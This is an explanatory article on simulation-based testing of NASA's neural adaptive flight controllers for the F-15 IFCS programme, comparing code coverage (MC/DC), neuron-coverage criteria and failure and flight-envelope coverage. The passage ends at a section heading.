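# Simulation-based testing and coverage criteria for neural flight controllers

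## The aircraft, the neural controllers and the testing problem

A neural flight controller uses a neural network to supply part of the commands that move an aircraft's control surfaces, or part of the aerodynamic model from which a computer calculates those commands. A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training so that the formula turns its inputs into useful outputs. Between the late 1990s and about 2012, NASA and its partners built several such controllers to help pilots fly damaged aircraft. They tested the controllers in simulation, where a computer calculates how the aircraft would respond, and then in flight, using software to introduce failures on purpose. Engineers can run many more tests in simulation than in flight, including dangerous ones, but they still need a way to decide when to stop. A coverage criterion gives them one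 by specifying how much of the program, the range of flight conditions or the list of possible failures a set of tests must exercise.

Much of this work took place on one heavily modified F-15 fighter, tail number 837, under a programme called the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS). Accidents motivated the programme. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, counted at least ten aircraft that had suffered major flight control failures in the previous thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths. Pilots have sometimes landed badly damaged aircraft, but Bomben, Smolka and colleagues (2006), in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, attributed most of those landings to unusual skill and luck. IFCS was meant to help pilots land damaged aircraft with less reliance on either.

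### Control surfaces and two kinds of failure

A pilot steers by deflecting movable surfaces into the airflow. Pitch is the nose moving up or down, roll is one wing dropping as the other rises, and yaw is the nose swinging left or right. On the test F-15, the stabilators provide most of the pitch and roll control. They are the two halves of the horizontal tail, and each pivots as a single piece. Tilting both the same way pitches the aircraft, while tilting them in opposite directions helps the ailerons, hinged panels on the wings, to roll it. Rudders on the two vertical fins control yaw.

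The aircraft also has canards, small wing-like surfaces ahead of the main wing. These tilt automatically with the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. They are not used to carry out the pilot's pitch commands, but with the canards fixed the aircraft is unstable, and a small disturbance in pitch grows instead of dying out. The stick has no mechanical link to any surface. Computers read the pilot's inputs and issue every command, so software can redistribute the work when a surface fails.

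If the left stabilator jams, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft, as Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009) explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. Engineers call this unwanted motion cross-coupling. A surface jammed away from its trim position, the setting that balances the aircraft in steady flight, also pushes constantly in one direction. The other surfaces then use some of their deflection to hold the aircraft level, which leaves less for manoeuvring. In a case that Bomben and colleagues recorded, with the left stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim, the right stabilator moved from 3.4 to 6.4 degrees to restore the balance in pitch, and each aileron moved by more than 5.5 degrees to stop the roll.

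A surface that tears away exerts no such constant push, but the aircraft loses both the control it gave and the steadying air loads on it, so the aircraft's natural stability changes too.

Near a steady flight condition, control engineers describe the aircraft's motion with the equation

dx/dt = A x + B u

Here x lists the state of the aircraft (its rates of rotation, angle of attack and so on) and u lists the deflections of the control surfaces. The matrix A holds the effects of the aircraft's own motion, and B holds the strength of each surface's effect. Damage that changes the aerodynamics, such as a bent wing, is an A-matrix failure. A jammed surface is a B-matrix failure, because it changes what the controls can do. This division is convenient for designing tests, but a lost stabilator would alter both matrices.

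*The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, a project summary of the second-generation design, reports that software simulated failures on the F-15 by holding or biasing the commands to its control surfaces. For a B-matrix failure, the software froze one stabilator at or near trim. For an A-matrix failure, it applied a canard multiplier, a factor on the canards' normal response to angle of attack. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth, 2008) explains that the multiplier imitates aerodynamic damage because the controller commands pitch only through the stabilators, so a change in the canards' automatic response affects it in the same way as a change in the airframe.

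### From a pre-trained network to Gen 2a

NASA and Boeing's Phantom Works division began with a pre-trained network, whose weights stay fixed in flight. It replaced large tables of wind-tunnel data. Given the speed, altitude, airflow angles and surface positions, it returned the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, the numbers that fill A and B. In the first flights, engineers only recorded the network's outputs. Later, a working controller used the derivatives to calculate its gains, the factors that set how strongly it responds. These flights ended in April 1999, according to Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues (2003) in *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System*.

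Engineers had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. Williams (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, reports that the team discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights, which had shown degraded handling in pitch. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team chose not to retrain the network, so the error became a test of whether a learning system could find it.

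The first-generation learning system, Gen 1, combined the pre-trained network with two new parts. A parameter identification algorithm estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's measured motion. An online-learning network, one whose weights change during flight, then stored the differences between those estimates and the pre-trained values, so that the system could recall them when the aircraft returned to a similar flight condition. In the summer of 2003 the team flew Gen 1, recording the learned corrections but not sending them to the controller. The algorithm detected a discrepancy, and its correction to one derivative, the change in pitching moment with angle of attack, was more than half of the pre-trained value.

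Gen 1 adapts indirectly, by working out how the aircraft has changed and then adjusting the controller. Gen 2 adapts directly. It measures the difference between the motion the pilot should get and the actual motion, and corrects the commands without identifying the cause. This makes it attractive for damage that no sensor can diagnose, but also puts the network's output much closer to the control surfaces.

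Four organisations shared the Gen 2 work. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California ran the flight tests, and NASA's Ames Research Center designed the networks. The Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia built the networks into the control laws, and Boeing programmed the flight control computers. NASA had scheduled the Gen 2 flights for early 2004, according to its public fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), but they began in early 2006. Burken's group published flight comparisons of Gen 2 and a revised version, Gen 2a, in 2009.

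### How the Gen 2 loop works

The pilot's stick movement first passes through a reference model, which converts it into the motion of an aircraft with good handling. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, give the model for roll as

desired roll rate / stick deflection = K / (τs + 1)

where K is a constant gain, τ a time constant and s the Laplace operator, the engineers' shorthand for differentiation with respect to time. After a sudden stick movement the desired roll rate climbs smoothly towards K times the deflection and covers about 63 percent of the distance in τ seconds. The pitch model is similar but also has a natural frequency and a damping. The engineers chose these values to earn the best of the military standard's grades for flying qualities.

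Dynamic inversion then solves the equation of motion backwards. The controller takes the angular acceleration that the reference model specifies, subtracts the acceleration that the aircraft's present motion will produce, and calculates the surface deflections needed for the remainder. If the onboard model of the aircraft were perfect, the response would match the reference. But the onboard model is a simplified model of an undamaged aircraft, so damage makes the calculated deflections wrong.

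A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) compensator deals with part of the resulting error. If e is the desired rate minus the measured rate, the compensator's correction is

U_dd = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Because these gains do not adapt, values that suit a healthy aircraft may be too weak, or badly matched across the axes, after a failure.

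This arrangement covers pitch and roll. The team used a conventional damping controller for yaw because dynamic inversion in all three axes had worsened cross-coupling when one side of the aircraft failed.

The online-learning networks add the last correction. Gen 2 has three, for roll, pitch and yaw, with six, seven and ten inputs respectively. They are sigma-pi networks, named for sums of products, which normally multiply inputs together before weighting and adding them. The IFCS team left out the multiplication to keep the number of weights small. Each network is therefore a weighted sum of its inputs, and the three have 23 weights in total. This is far simpler than the term "neural network" now suggests. The pitch network's inputs were the forward command, the proportional and integral errors, signals from the roll and yaw axes, the angle of attack and a constant. Bosworth notes that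 changing some of the weights is mathematically equivalent to changing the controller's existing gains. Other weights create connections that the original controller lacked. For instance, as the weight on angle of attack grows, the stabilators respond more strongly to angle of attack, which can replace stability lost at the canards.

Two equations define the network's output and its learning:

U_ad = Wᵀ B_a

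dW/dt = −G (Z B_a + L |Z| W)

The symbols have these meanings:

- U_ad is the network's correction to the commanded acceleration.
- W is the list of weights. Wᵀ B_a means that each weight multiplies its own input and the results are added.
- B_a is the basis function, here simply the list of inputs. It has nothing to do with the control matrix B.
- Z is the learning signal, a weighted sum of the tracking error, its integral and, in the fullest version of the law, its rate of change.
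- G is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning.
- L is the error-modification term, which restrains the growth of the weights.

The product Z B_a makes each weight change according to the error that accompanies its input. If the aircraft lags behind the reference whenever an input is positive, that input's weight moves steadily in one direction. The minus sign is needed because the controller subtracts U_ad from the command, so the two signs cancel and the correction opposes the error.

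The second term keeps this from going on for ever. For a single weight with a constant input and an error that never changes sign, the two terms balance when the size of the weight reaches |B_a|/L. A larger error gets the weight there faster but does not change where the terms balance. When Z is zero, the weight stays the same.

Gen 2 also used dead zones, thresholds below which the network ignored the error, so that the network would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft. The team set them at 120 percent of the errors seen in simulated flight without failures. Fixed limits on the weights and separate monitors that could disconnect the network gave further protection. The network ran on a single research computer with no backup. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that this design was simpler to build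 but riskier.

### Why Gen 2 needed revision

The design came with a Lyapunov stability proof, a mathematical argument that the tracking error and the weights remain within bounds. The proof does not rule out an oscillation of constant size, which is also bounded. With a locked stabilator, Gen 2 was prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. With the stabilator locked at trim, pilots on average rated precise formation flying worse with the network on than with it off.

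Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble to Gen 2's use of the PID correction U_dd as an input to the networks. U_dd and the learning signal Z come from the same error and usually have the same sign, so their product pushes the weight in one direction even when the error is small. The growing weight acts as extra gain. There was also a delay of four or five computer frames, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, between the network and the flight computer, and high gain combined with delay causes oscillation. The oscillation produces more error, which makes the weight grow faster.

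Gen 2a removed U_dd from the inputs and relied on reference signals and measured motion instead. It used one dead zone per axis instead of one per input, and gave the yaw network information about sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side. It slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres by dividing G by a number that rose with the size of the inputs. It also multiplied the old weights at each step by a factor between 0 and 1, so that they decayed unless new errors renewed them.

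### The testing problem

A pre-trained network can be tested in a familiar way. Its weights are fixed, so engineers can calculate the expected output for any input and compare it with the actual output, which gives a definite answer at every test point. A sample specification in Mackall and colleagues allows a maximum error of 15 percent in any derivative and an average error below 5 percent, measured on data not used for training. This check is limited, as the nozzle mistake shows, because a network can reproduce its data accurately even when the data describe the wrong aircraft.

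Online learning removes that convenience. Nothing in the learning law is random, so NASA's 2002 description of the learning software as "non-deterministic" is misleading. The same starting weights and the same sequence of inputs give the same behaviour. The difficulty is that the behaviour depends on the whole sequence. Gen 2 updates its weights 80 times a second, and each update adds to the last, so the present weights depend on everything learned since the network started. Two aircraft at the same speed and altitude, with the same failure and the same stick input, can respond differently because their pilots flew different manoeuvres five minutes earlier.

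Flight data support this. With a severe canard failure, a pilot performed a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth at an increasing rate, and then repeated it without resetting the network. Bosworth found that the weights kept changing and that one reached its limit during the second sweep. Afterwards, the aircraft followed the reference model more closely but had a smaller stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth concedes that the fast part of a sweep does not occur in normal flying. However, a gust or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

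Prior learning did not always help the pilot. One of the pilots in Bomben and colleagues' study flew training manoeuvres before a task that required holding a gun sight on a turning aircraft. On the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is the best rating and 10 the worst, the rating for acquiring the target improved from 4 to 3 with the stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim, but worsened from 3 to 5 with it locked at 2 degrees. Single ratings from one pilot are weak evidence about which kind of training helps, but they do not support the idea that more learning is always safer.

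A simulation run that inserts a failure, flies one manoeuvre and stops therefore tests only one of a practically unlimited number of learning histories. The decay term in Gen 2a eases the problem because the influence of old manoeuvres fades. Recent manoeuvres still have an influence, though, so the tester still has to choose which to fly and in what order.

The list of possible failures is also open-ended. Williams-Hayes (2005), in *Flight Test Implementation of a Second Generation Intelligent Flight Control System*, names both locked surfaces and unforeseen damage among the conditions the programme hoped to handle. Engineers can test a locked surface and specific examples of torn or bent structure, but once they have tuned the controller for an example, it is no longer unforeseen. Bomben and colleagues had this problem with Gen 2, which needed a great deal of tuning, often in the piloted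 simulator. They wrote that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". A controller tuned until it handles the simulator's failures will pass tests built from those failures, but passing them is weak evidence that it can handle damage nobody thought to simulate.

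## What code coverage shows about a neural controller

Civil aviation already had a rule, based on the program's code, for deciding when software tests were thorough enough. It appears in DO-178B, which the US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterparts used when approving airborne software. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) notes that a later edition, DO-178C, has replaced it. The standard sorts software into levels, from A for the most critical to E for the least, and the higher levels require more thorough checks. NASA flew the IFCS pre-trained network under its own rules, as software for an experimental vehicle, but Mackall and colleagues list DO-178B as further guidance.

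Structural coverage is the share of the code that a set of tests has executed. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains its role in the standard. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that the tests never reached. Such code may point to a missing test or an unwritten requirement. It may also do something that nobody asked for. Finding unintended functions is a main reason for measuring coverage, since tests of the intended functions may never execute them.

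DO-178B does not let testers fill gaps in code coverage by writing tests from the code. A tester who works from the code tends to accept its output as correct, and cannot notice a requirement the programmers forgot to implement.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

A condition is a single true-or-false test, such as "the Mach number is at most 0.85". A decision is the whole expression that determines what the program does next, and it may join several conditions with "and" or "or". DO-178B uses three main measures:

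- Statement coverage means that the tests execute every statement at least once. Levels A, B and C require it.
- Decision coverage means that every decision comes out true at least once and false at least once. Levels A and B require it.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that every condition also takes both values, and that the tests show each condition changing the decision by itself. Only level A requires it.

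Mackall and colleagues, for example, give sample requirements for the pre-trained network on the F-15. The software limits the angle of attack to 20 degrees before passing it to the network, but only if the Mach number is at most 0.85 (condition A) or the altitude is at least 25,000 feet (condition B). The table compares this rule with two possible programming mistakes: writing "and" instead of "or", and leaving out B.

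| Test | Flight condition | A | B | Correct rule: A or B | Mistake: A and B | Mistake: A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mach 0.7, 10,000 ft | true | false | true | false | true |
| 2 | Mach 1.2, 30,000 ft | false | true | true | false | false |
| 3 | Mach 1.2, 10,000 ft | false | false | false | false | false |
| 4 | Mach 0.7, 30,000 ft | true | true | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 3 achieve decision coverage, because the correct rule is true in one and false in the other, but they would not reveal that B was missing. Tests 3 and 4 give each condition both values, yet all three versions of the rule give the same results on them. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3, which together expose both mistakes. Only A differs between tests 1 and 3, and only B differs between tests 2 and 3, so each pair isolates the effect of one condition.

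A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite software from five airborne units in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

### Why one run can cover a network

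MC/DC is demanding when a program makes complicated choices, and a neural network makes almost none. Each artificial neuron in the pre-trained network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. For two inputs the calculation is

y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Suppose the correct weights are 0.8 and −0.3, and an error has turned the first into −0.8. With both inputs at 1, the correct neuron gives 0.46 and the faulty one −0.80, so a tester who knows the right answer will see the fault. With inputs of 0 and 1, both give −0.29, because the wrong weight is multiplied by zero. That single run executes every line and returns the expected answer, so the faulty neuron passes with full coverage, and no structural measure gives the tester a reason to try another input.

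The code for a larger network repeats the same calculation in loops. Each loop has one decision, whether any inputs remain, which is true until no inputs remain and then false. One run therefore achieves both decision coverage and MC/DC, whatever the weights are.

The few real branches in the pre-trained network's specification limit its inputs. For example, the software raises any Mach number below 0.2 to 0.2 and treats any altitude above 50,000 feet as 50,000. Three runs would exercise most of these limits both ways: one with every input too low, one with every input too high, and one at Mach 1.2 and 10,000 feet with the other inputs in range. They would even achieve MC/DC for the rule in the table. The specification called for 34 sets of training data, each with roughly 500 to 100,000 records, because the network must compute so much correctly. Coverage needs far fewer runs because it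 depends only on a few comparisons on the inputs.

Online learning adds few branches to the code. The Gen 2 learning law consists of sums, products and an absolute value, with dead zones and weight limits around them. The first update executes all of it except the branches in those limits. During the next minute the program repeats the same lines 4,800 times, and the weights can change greatly without increasing coverage.

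Path coverage is a stricter measure that counts complete routes through the code instead of individual branches. It is practical for a single pass through a small module but infeasible across repeated updates, because even one dead zone creates two routes at each update, one where the controller adapts and one where it doesn't. At 80 updates a second, one second of flight has up to 2⁸⁰ routes, or about 10²⁴.

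### What full coverage does and does not establish

Full statement coverage shows that the tests executed every line, so no line will run for the first time in flight. Testers learn more from it in the software around the network, where choices are discrete. On the F-15, the pilot used cockpit menus to select the flight limits, which failure to inject and which network to engage. If the aircraft left the selected limits, the system returned to its conventional control laws. A fault in an untested branch of this logic could leave the network connected when it should have disconnected.

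Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues observe in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a non-adaptive program nearly always supervises the learning part of an adaptive controller, and that this supervisor usually moves between a finite number of states. Structural coverage of the supervisor is informative because its branches correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, as they do in ordinary avionics.

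However, executing a line does not show that it works for every value. IFCS code contained an exponential with no guard on its input, a flaw that a run with ordinary values might not reveal. Coverage also does not test the requirements or the data behind the code. The pre-trained network learned from data for the wrong engine nozzles. Coverage would not have revealed this, because the code correctly calculated the derivatives for the wrong aircraft. Nor would it have revealed that Gen 2 built up weight from its own error correction, because that fault lay in the choice of network inputs rather than in its implementation.

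Larson and colleagues describe configuration files in Gen 2a that held the networks' gains, dead zones and weight limits, which engineers could change without recompiling the flight program. The team used a new file to correct some of the faults that formal testing had found, then repeated a selection of tests. Because changing a gain in such a file doesn't change the code, the old coverage result would still be accurate even if the aircraft now responded differently.

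Networks also undermine the standard's method of finding unintended functions. In ordinary software, an unwanted function often occupies its own piece of code, which the requirements-based tests fail to reach. In a network, the same lines produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, argued in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that 100 percent structural coverage is too easy to reach for a network and cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. Individual weights and lines of network code also do not represent design choices that an engineer could trace to a requirement, so the standard's usual check that code traces to requirements loses its meaning.

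### NASA kept structural coverage

It would be easy to conclude that NASA's engineers abandoned code coverage for neural controllers. They kept it, but gave it a limited job.

The 2002 guide by Mackall and colleagues separates a network's software from its training. Engineers had traditionally treated networks as black boxes, testing only inputs and outputs. NASA researchers divided the network code into modules so that testers could examine its internal logic, which is called white-box testing. The guide calls for unit tests of all paths through the network code and checks of its interfaces and timing, though it notes that testing every path is usually feasible only for small units. Its recommendations from the pre-trained network that flew also require tests of every possible path through the software. For the online-learning network in Gen 1, the guide recommends white-box tests of each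 module.

Other checks cover the training data, the rule for stopping training and the smoothness of the output between known points. In one sample, the training data include sideslip angles of 2, 5 and 7.5 degrees, and the test data include the midpoints, 3.5 and 6.25 degrees. A network that had only memorised its training points could fail this check, even though every point would execute the same code. The guide's two sets of checks therefore complement each other, and the division is sound for a pre-trained network. It leaves a gap for online learning, because training continues in flight, after these checks have ended. The guide states that it does not deal comprehensively with online-learning networks.

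In 2005, Jacklin and colleagues still defined simulation coverage in structural terms. Their definition, essentially that of MC/DC, counts the decisions and conditions that the simulation runs have exercised, the conditions that have independently affected a decision, and the entry and exit points tested. Yet the tools they describe for improving simulation coverage vary flight conditions and controller parameters and search for instability. A thousand such runs could explore a thousand different situations without executing one new branch, so the definition measures almost none of what these tools add. Jacklin and colleagues knew that test runs cannot guarantee the absence of problems, but they had not yet replaced the structural measure with one that suited their methods.

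The formal tests for Gen 2a, which Larson and colleagues published in 2009, also included path coverage, along with tests of the data links, simulated structural loads, system failures, and piloted flight with and without the networks. The team also had to check code that no programmer had written line by line. Engineers drew the controller as block diagrams in Simulink, a program for modelling control systems, and a code generator translated the diagrams into C. They ran the same test case in the original model, in the C code on an ordinary computer, and on the flight hardware connected to a simulation. The last comparison needed a tolerance because the aircraft's data bus reduced 64-bit numbers to 16 bits. Comparing the results could reveal a translation error that produced a wrong number even though every line of code had run.

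The draft industry standard for machine learning in aircraft that Cofer described in 2023 still treats the trained model separately from the code. Engineers first check the model, including how it responds to new inputs and to small disturbances. They then implement it and verify the resulting software by traditional methods.

Another approach lowers the assurance level that the network has to meet. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) called traditional coverage metrics inadequate for machine learning and designed a system that reads airport signs with two dissimilar networks. A monitor suppresses the output when the networks disagree. The team argues that the whole system can therefore meet level C although each network meets only level D, where DO-178B does not require structural coverage. The safety argument then depends largely on the two networks failing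 in different ways, so the team used separate training data, programming languages and developers.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Since a network's behaviour depends on its weights, researchers later tried to define coverage inside the network. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DeepXplore, a 2017 testing system. DeepXplore measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

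Neuron coverage proved almost as easy to satisfy as statement coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100 percent, and adds that unusual behaviour can still appear after full coverage. Researchers responded with finer measures. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and requires tests to produce an output in every section. Another measures whether tests produce outputs outside the range seen in training.

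*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) borrows directly from MC/DC. It treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons feeding it from the previous layer as its conditions. Each neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so it is in effect off or on. Of the paper's four criteria, sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. It requires a pair of test inputs that switches one neuron in the earlier layer, leaves the others in that layer unswitched, and switches a neuron in the next layer. The other three criteria replace one or both of the switches with a sufficiently large change in value.

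The team tried the criteria on ten small networks that recognised handwritten digits. The tests it generated achieved 86.7 to 100 percent sign-sign coverage. Between 5.8 and 18.9 percent of the test pairs were adversarial examples, in which a network gives two nearly identical images different labels. Searching for coverage therefore found errors in the networks, and full coverage was hard to reach.

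The criterion is less like MC/DC than it appears, though, because a neuron that stays on can still change its value. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a neuron's weighted sum is 2a − 7b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of three earlier neurons. Between the two test inputs, a falls from 0.4 to 0 and switches off, b rises from 0 to 2, which does not count as a switch, and c stays at 0. The sum falls from 0.8 to −14 and the later neuron switches off, so the criterion treats the effect of a as covered. But if b had stayed at 0, the sum would have been 0 and the later neuron would have remained on by the paper's definition, so the change in b caused the switch. MC/DC avoids this confusion because its conditions are either true or false, so a condition that does not switch has not changed at all.

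Critics also disputed the assumption behind any such measure that one test can represent others in the same region. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that adversarial examples occur throughout the regions these criteria define. If every region contains both inputs that pass and inputs that fail, testing one input per region gives little evidence about the rest. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Harel's group, which found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural test inputs and can even be associated with poorer fault detection.

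Defenders of coverage responded with better tools and measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports several measures, including the MC/DC-like one, to help developers understand and debug a network. In 2023 Yuan's group proposed Neural Coverage, which drops the on-off threshold and measures how widely each layer's outputs vary and how they vary together.

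Kim and colleagues reviewed that proposal in 2026 and found that it lacked basic properties of a coverage measure. Their simplest example is a neuron that gives outputs of 10 and −10 in two tests. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the tester has run more tests. Yuan's group had avoided such falls by ignoring any test that did not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images for real networks, the score varied by up to 10.42 percent. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

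The review does not reject neuron coverage entirely. Kim and colleagues point out that a set of tests consisting only of rare, difficult cases may find many faults while covering little, so a weak link between coverage and adversarial examples is not enough to reject a measure. They ask that coverage never fall when tests are added, that it not depend on the order of the tests, and that testers be able to use it to decide when to stop. A fixed list of regions to cover makes these requirements easier to meet, but they leave open whether a continuous measure could also meet them. They also recommend judging each criterion by whether it helps find many kinds of faults, either real or deliberately inserted.

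Later evidence from much larger networks supports a modest role for these measures. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the criteria responded mainly to novelty. They were better at tracking how varied the tests were, doing so for one form of diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and for another in 30. A tester could reasonably use them to spot a repetitive set of tests, but not to conclude that the tests have found the errors.

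Neuron coverage would have had little to measure in the Gen 2 controller, whose three networks were weighted sums with no inner layers of neurons. The measure also assumes that the weights stay fixed during testing. Kim and colleagues insist that a coverage score should not depend on the order of the tests, which is reasonable for a fixed network, where order makes no difference. But order does affect an online-learning network, because its weights carry over from one manoeuvre to the next.

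## Choosing the failures and flight conditions to test

A test team needs a list of situations to fly and a way to measure how much of the list it has tested, because code coverage doesn't identify those situations. Failure coverage is the share of the listed failures, severities and combinations that the tests include. Input coverage describes how thoroughly the tests sample the flight conditions, the parameters and the pilot's inputs. Both depend on what the team puts on the list. Williams-Hayes included unforeseen damage in the goal of IFCS, so the list for that project had no natural end.

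### The Gen 2a menu

Larson and colleagues print one of the eight sets of options on the Gen 2a failure menu, and it contains 13 failures. Five are stabilator locks, which freeze the left stabilator at −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 degrees from trim. The other eight are canard multipliers of −0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

The angle of a lock is an offset from the surface's trim position, so the same lock setting can freeze the surface in different positions. In an example from Bomben and colleagues, the left stabilator's trim position was 3.3 degrees, so a −4 degree lock held it at −0.7 degrees. At another speed, the trim position would differ, and so would the locked position. A lock at 0 degrees holds the surface at its trim position, so it is balanced only while the aircraft stays near the flight condition in which the software applied the lock.

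A canard multiplier of 1 is normal, 0 holds the canards still, and −0.5 moves them half as far as usual in the wrong direction. Its effect on pitch follows from two equations:

dq/dt = M_α α + M_c δ_c + other terms

δ_c = k K α

Here q is the pitch rate, α the angle of attack and δ_c the canard deflection. K is the normal canard movement per degree of angle of attack, and k is the multiplier. M_α and M_c give the pitching acceleration that each degree of α or δ_c produces. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

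dq/dt = (M_α + k K M_c) α + other terms

The multiplier therefore mainly changes the entry of the matrix A that links angle of attack to pitching motion. The eight multipliers sample this one kind of change well, but they don't cover most of the other ways damage could alter A.

The menu also offered two envelopes, the sets of flight limits outside which the research system disconnected.

| Quantity | Gentler envelope | Wider envelope |
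|---|---|---|
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
| Roll rate | ±75°/s | ±300°/s |
| Pitch rate | ±45°/s | ±60°/s |
| Yaw rate | ±15°/s | ±60°/s |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | same |
| Sideslip | ±5° | same |
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | same |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | same |
| Dynamic pressure | 253 to 733 lb/ft² | same |

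Dynamic pressure is half the air density multiplied by the square of the speed, and the air loads on a surface rise in proportion to it. For the most severe failures, the locks at 4 degrees either way and the −0.5 multiplier, the upper limit on dynamic pressure was lowered to 550 pounds per square foot. This is three quarters of the usual limit, so the maximum load from a given deflection was also a quarter lower than at the usual limit.

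These limits interact. Mach 0.6 at 30,000 feet is inside both the speed range and the altitude range, but in a standard atmosphere its dynamic pressure is only about 158 pounds per square foot, well below the minimum. At 35,000 feet the aircraft has to fly at Mach 0.85 or faster to stay inside the envelope. At 15,000 feet it can reach about Mach 0.94 with a mild failure but only 0.81 with a severe one. A tester who picked speed and altitude independently, each from its own range, would waste many runs on conditions in which the research system would disconnect.

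Finally, the pilot chose one of 13 network settings. Five were versions of the sigma-pi network. The other eight came from two newer networks, each with four sources for the sideslip signal. The team offered several sources because it was unsure of the signal's quality.

### How much of the menu the team tested

Counting the healthy aircraft as a fourteenth case, the published set gives

14 failure cases × 13 network settings × 2 envelopes = 364 combinations

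Flying each case with the network off, for comparison, adds another 28 runs. None of these runs vary speed, altitude or manoeuvre. Two flight conditions and six manoeuvres would raise the 364 runs to 4,368, although the gentler envelope rules out hard turns. If the network learns online, the order of manoeuvres also matters. Flying two different manoeuvres in each run would give 30 ordered pairs instead of six single manoeuvres, for a total of 21,840 runs. Testers can reduce this number, for example with three-way coverage, which requires only that every combination of values of any three parameters occur in at least one run.

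These totals count the available options, not the tests run. Larson and colleagues report that the team used "numerous" test cards to test all three types of network with and without failures, but they do not list the combinations. In the one card they reproduce, which is for an aircraft with no failures, a pilot flew pitch changes, banked turns and a tightening 3 g turn in the simulator, once at high dynamic pressure and once at low.

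The Gen 2 flights, which drew on the same set of 13 failures, are better documented. Bomben and colleagues put the number of possible configurations at about 450 and tested only a small subset. Pilots flew all eight canard multipliers but only three of the five stabilator locks (0, −2 and −4 degrees). A table in the paper lists the locks at 2 and 4 degrees under "failure conditions tested", but according to the text, the team failed the stabilator in only three positions.

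By that count, flight tests covered 11 of the 13 failures, or 85 percent. But the pilots flew the demanding formation and tracking tasks with only 5 of the 13 (38 percent): the three locks and two of the multipliers, 0.2 and −0.5. They flew all of these tasks at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, a dynamic pressure of about 383 pounds per square foot. The team had chosen a second condition, Mach 0.9 at 25,000 feet, but had not yet let the networks adapt there. Failure coverage therefore means little unless the report also states what the aircraft had to do during each failure.

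Testing only the worst case of each failure type saves effort, but it can miss handling problems in cases expected to be milder. In their 2006 simulations, Burken and colleagues used only the −0.5 multiplier and the −4 degree lock. This makes sense for structural loads, which tend to grow with the offset, but it can fail for handling. The team had predicted that the lock at trim would be the mildest. In formation flight without the network, however, both pilots rated the aircraft more prone to pilot-induced oscillation with the lock at trim than with the lock at −4 degrees. In the 3 g tracking task, one pilot's ratings were worse with the lock at −4 degrees.

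Practice may explain some of the difference, because the pilots flew the failures in order of expected severity, and Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that pilots could get used to them. The ratings still suggest that the order of severity depends on the task, so a test at the largest angle is a poor substitute for tests at smaller angles.

### Why the team chose these failures

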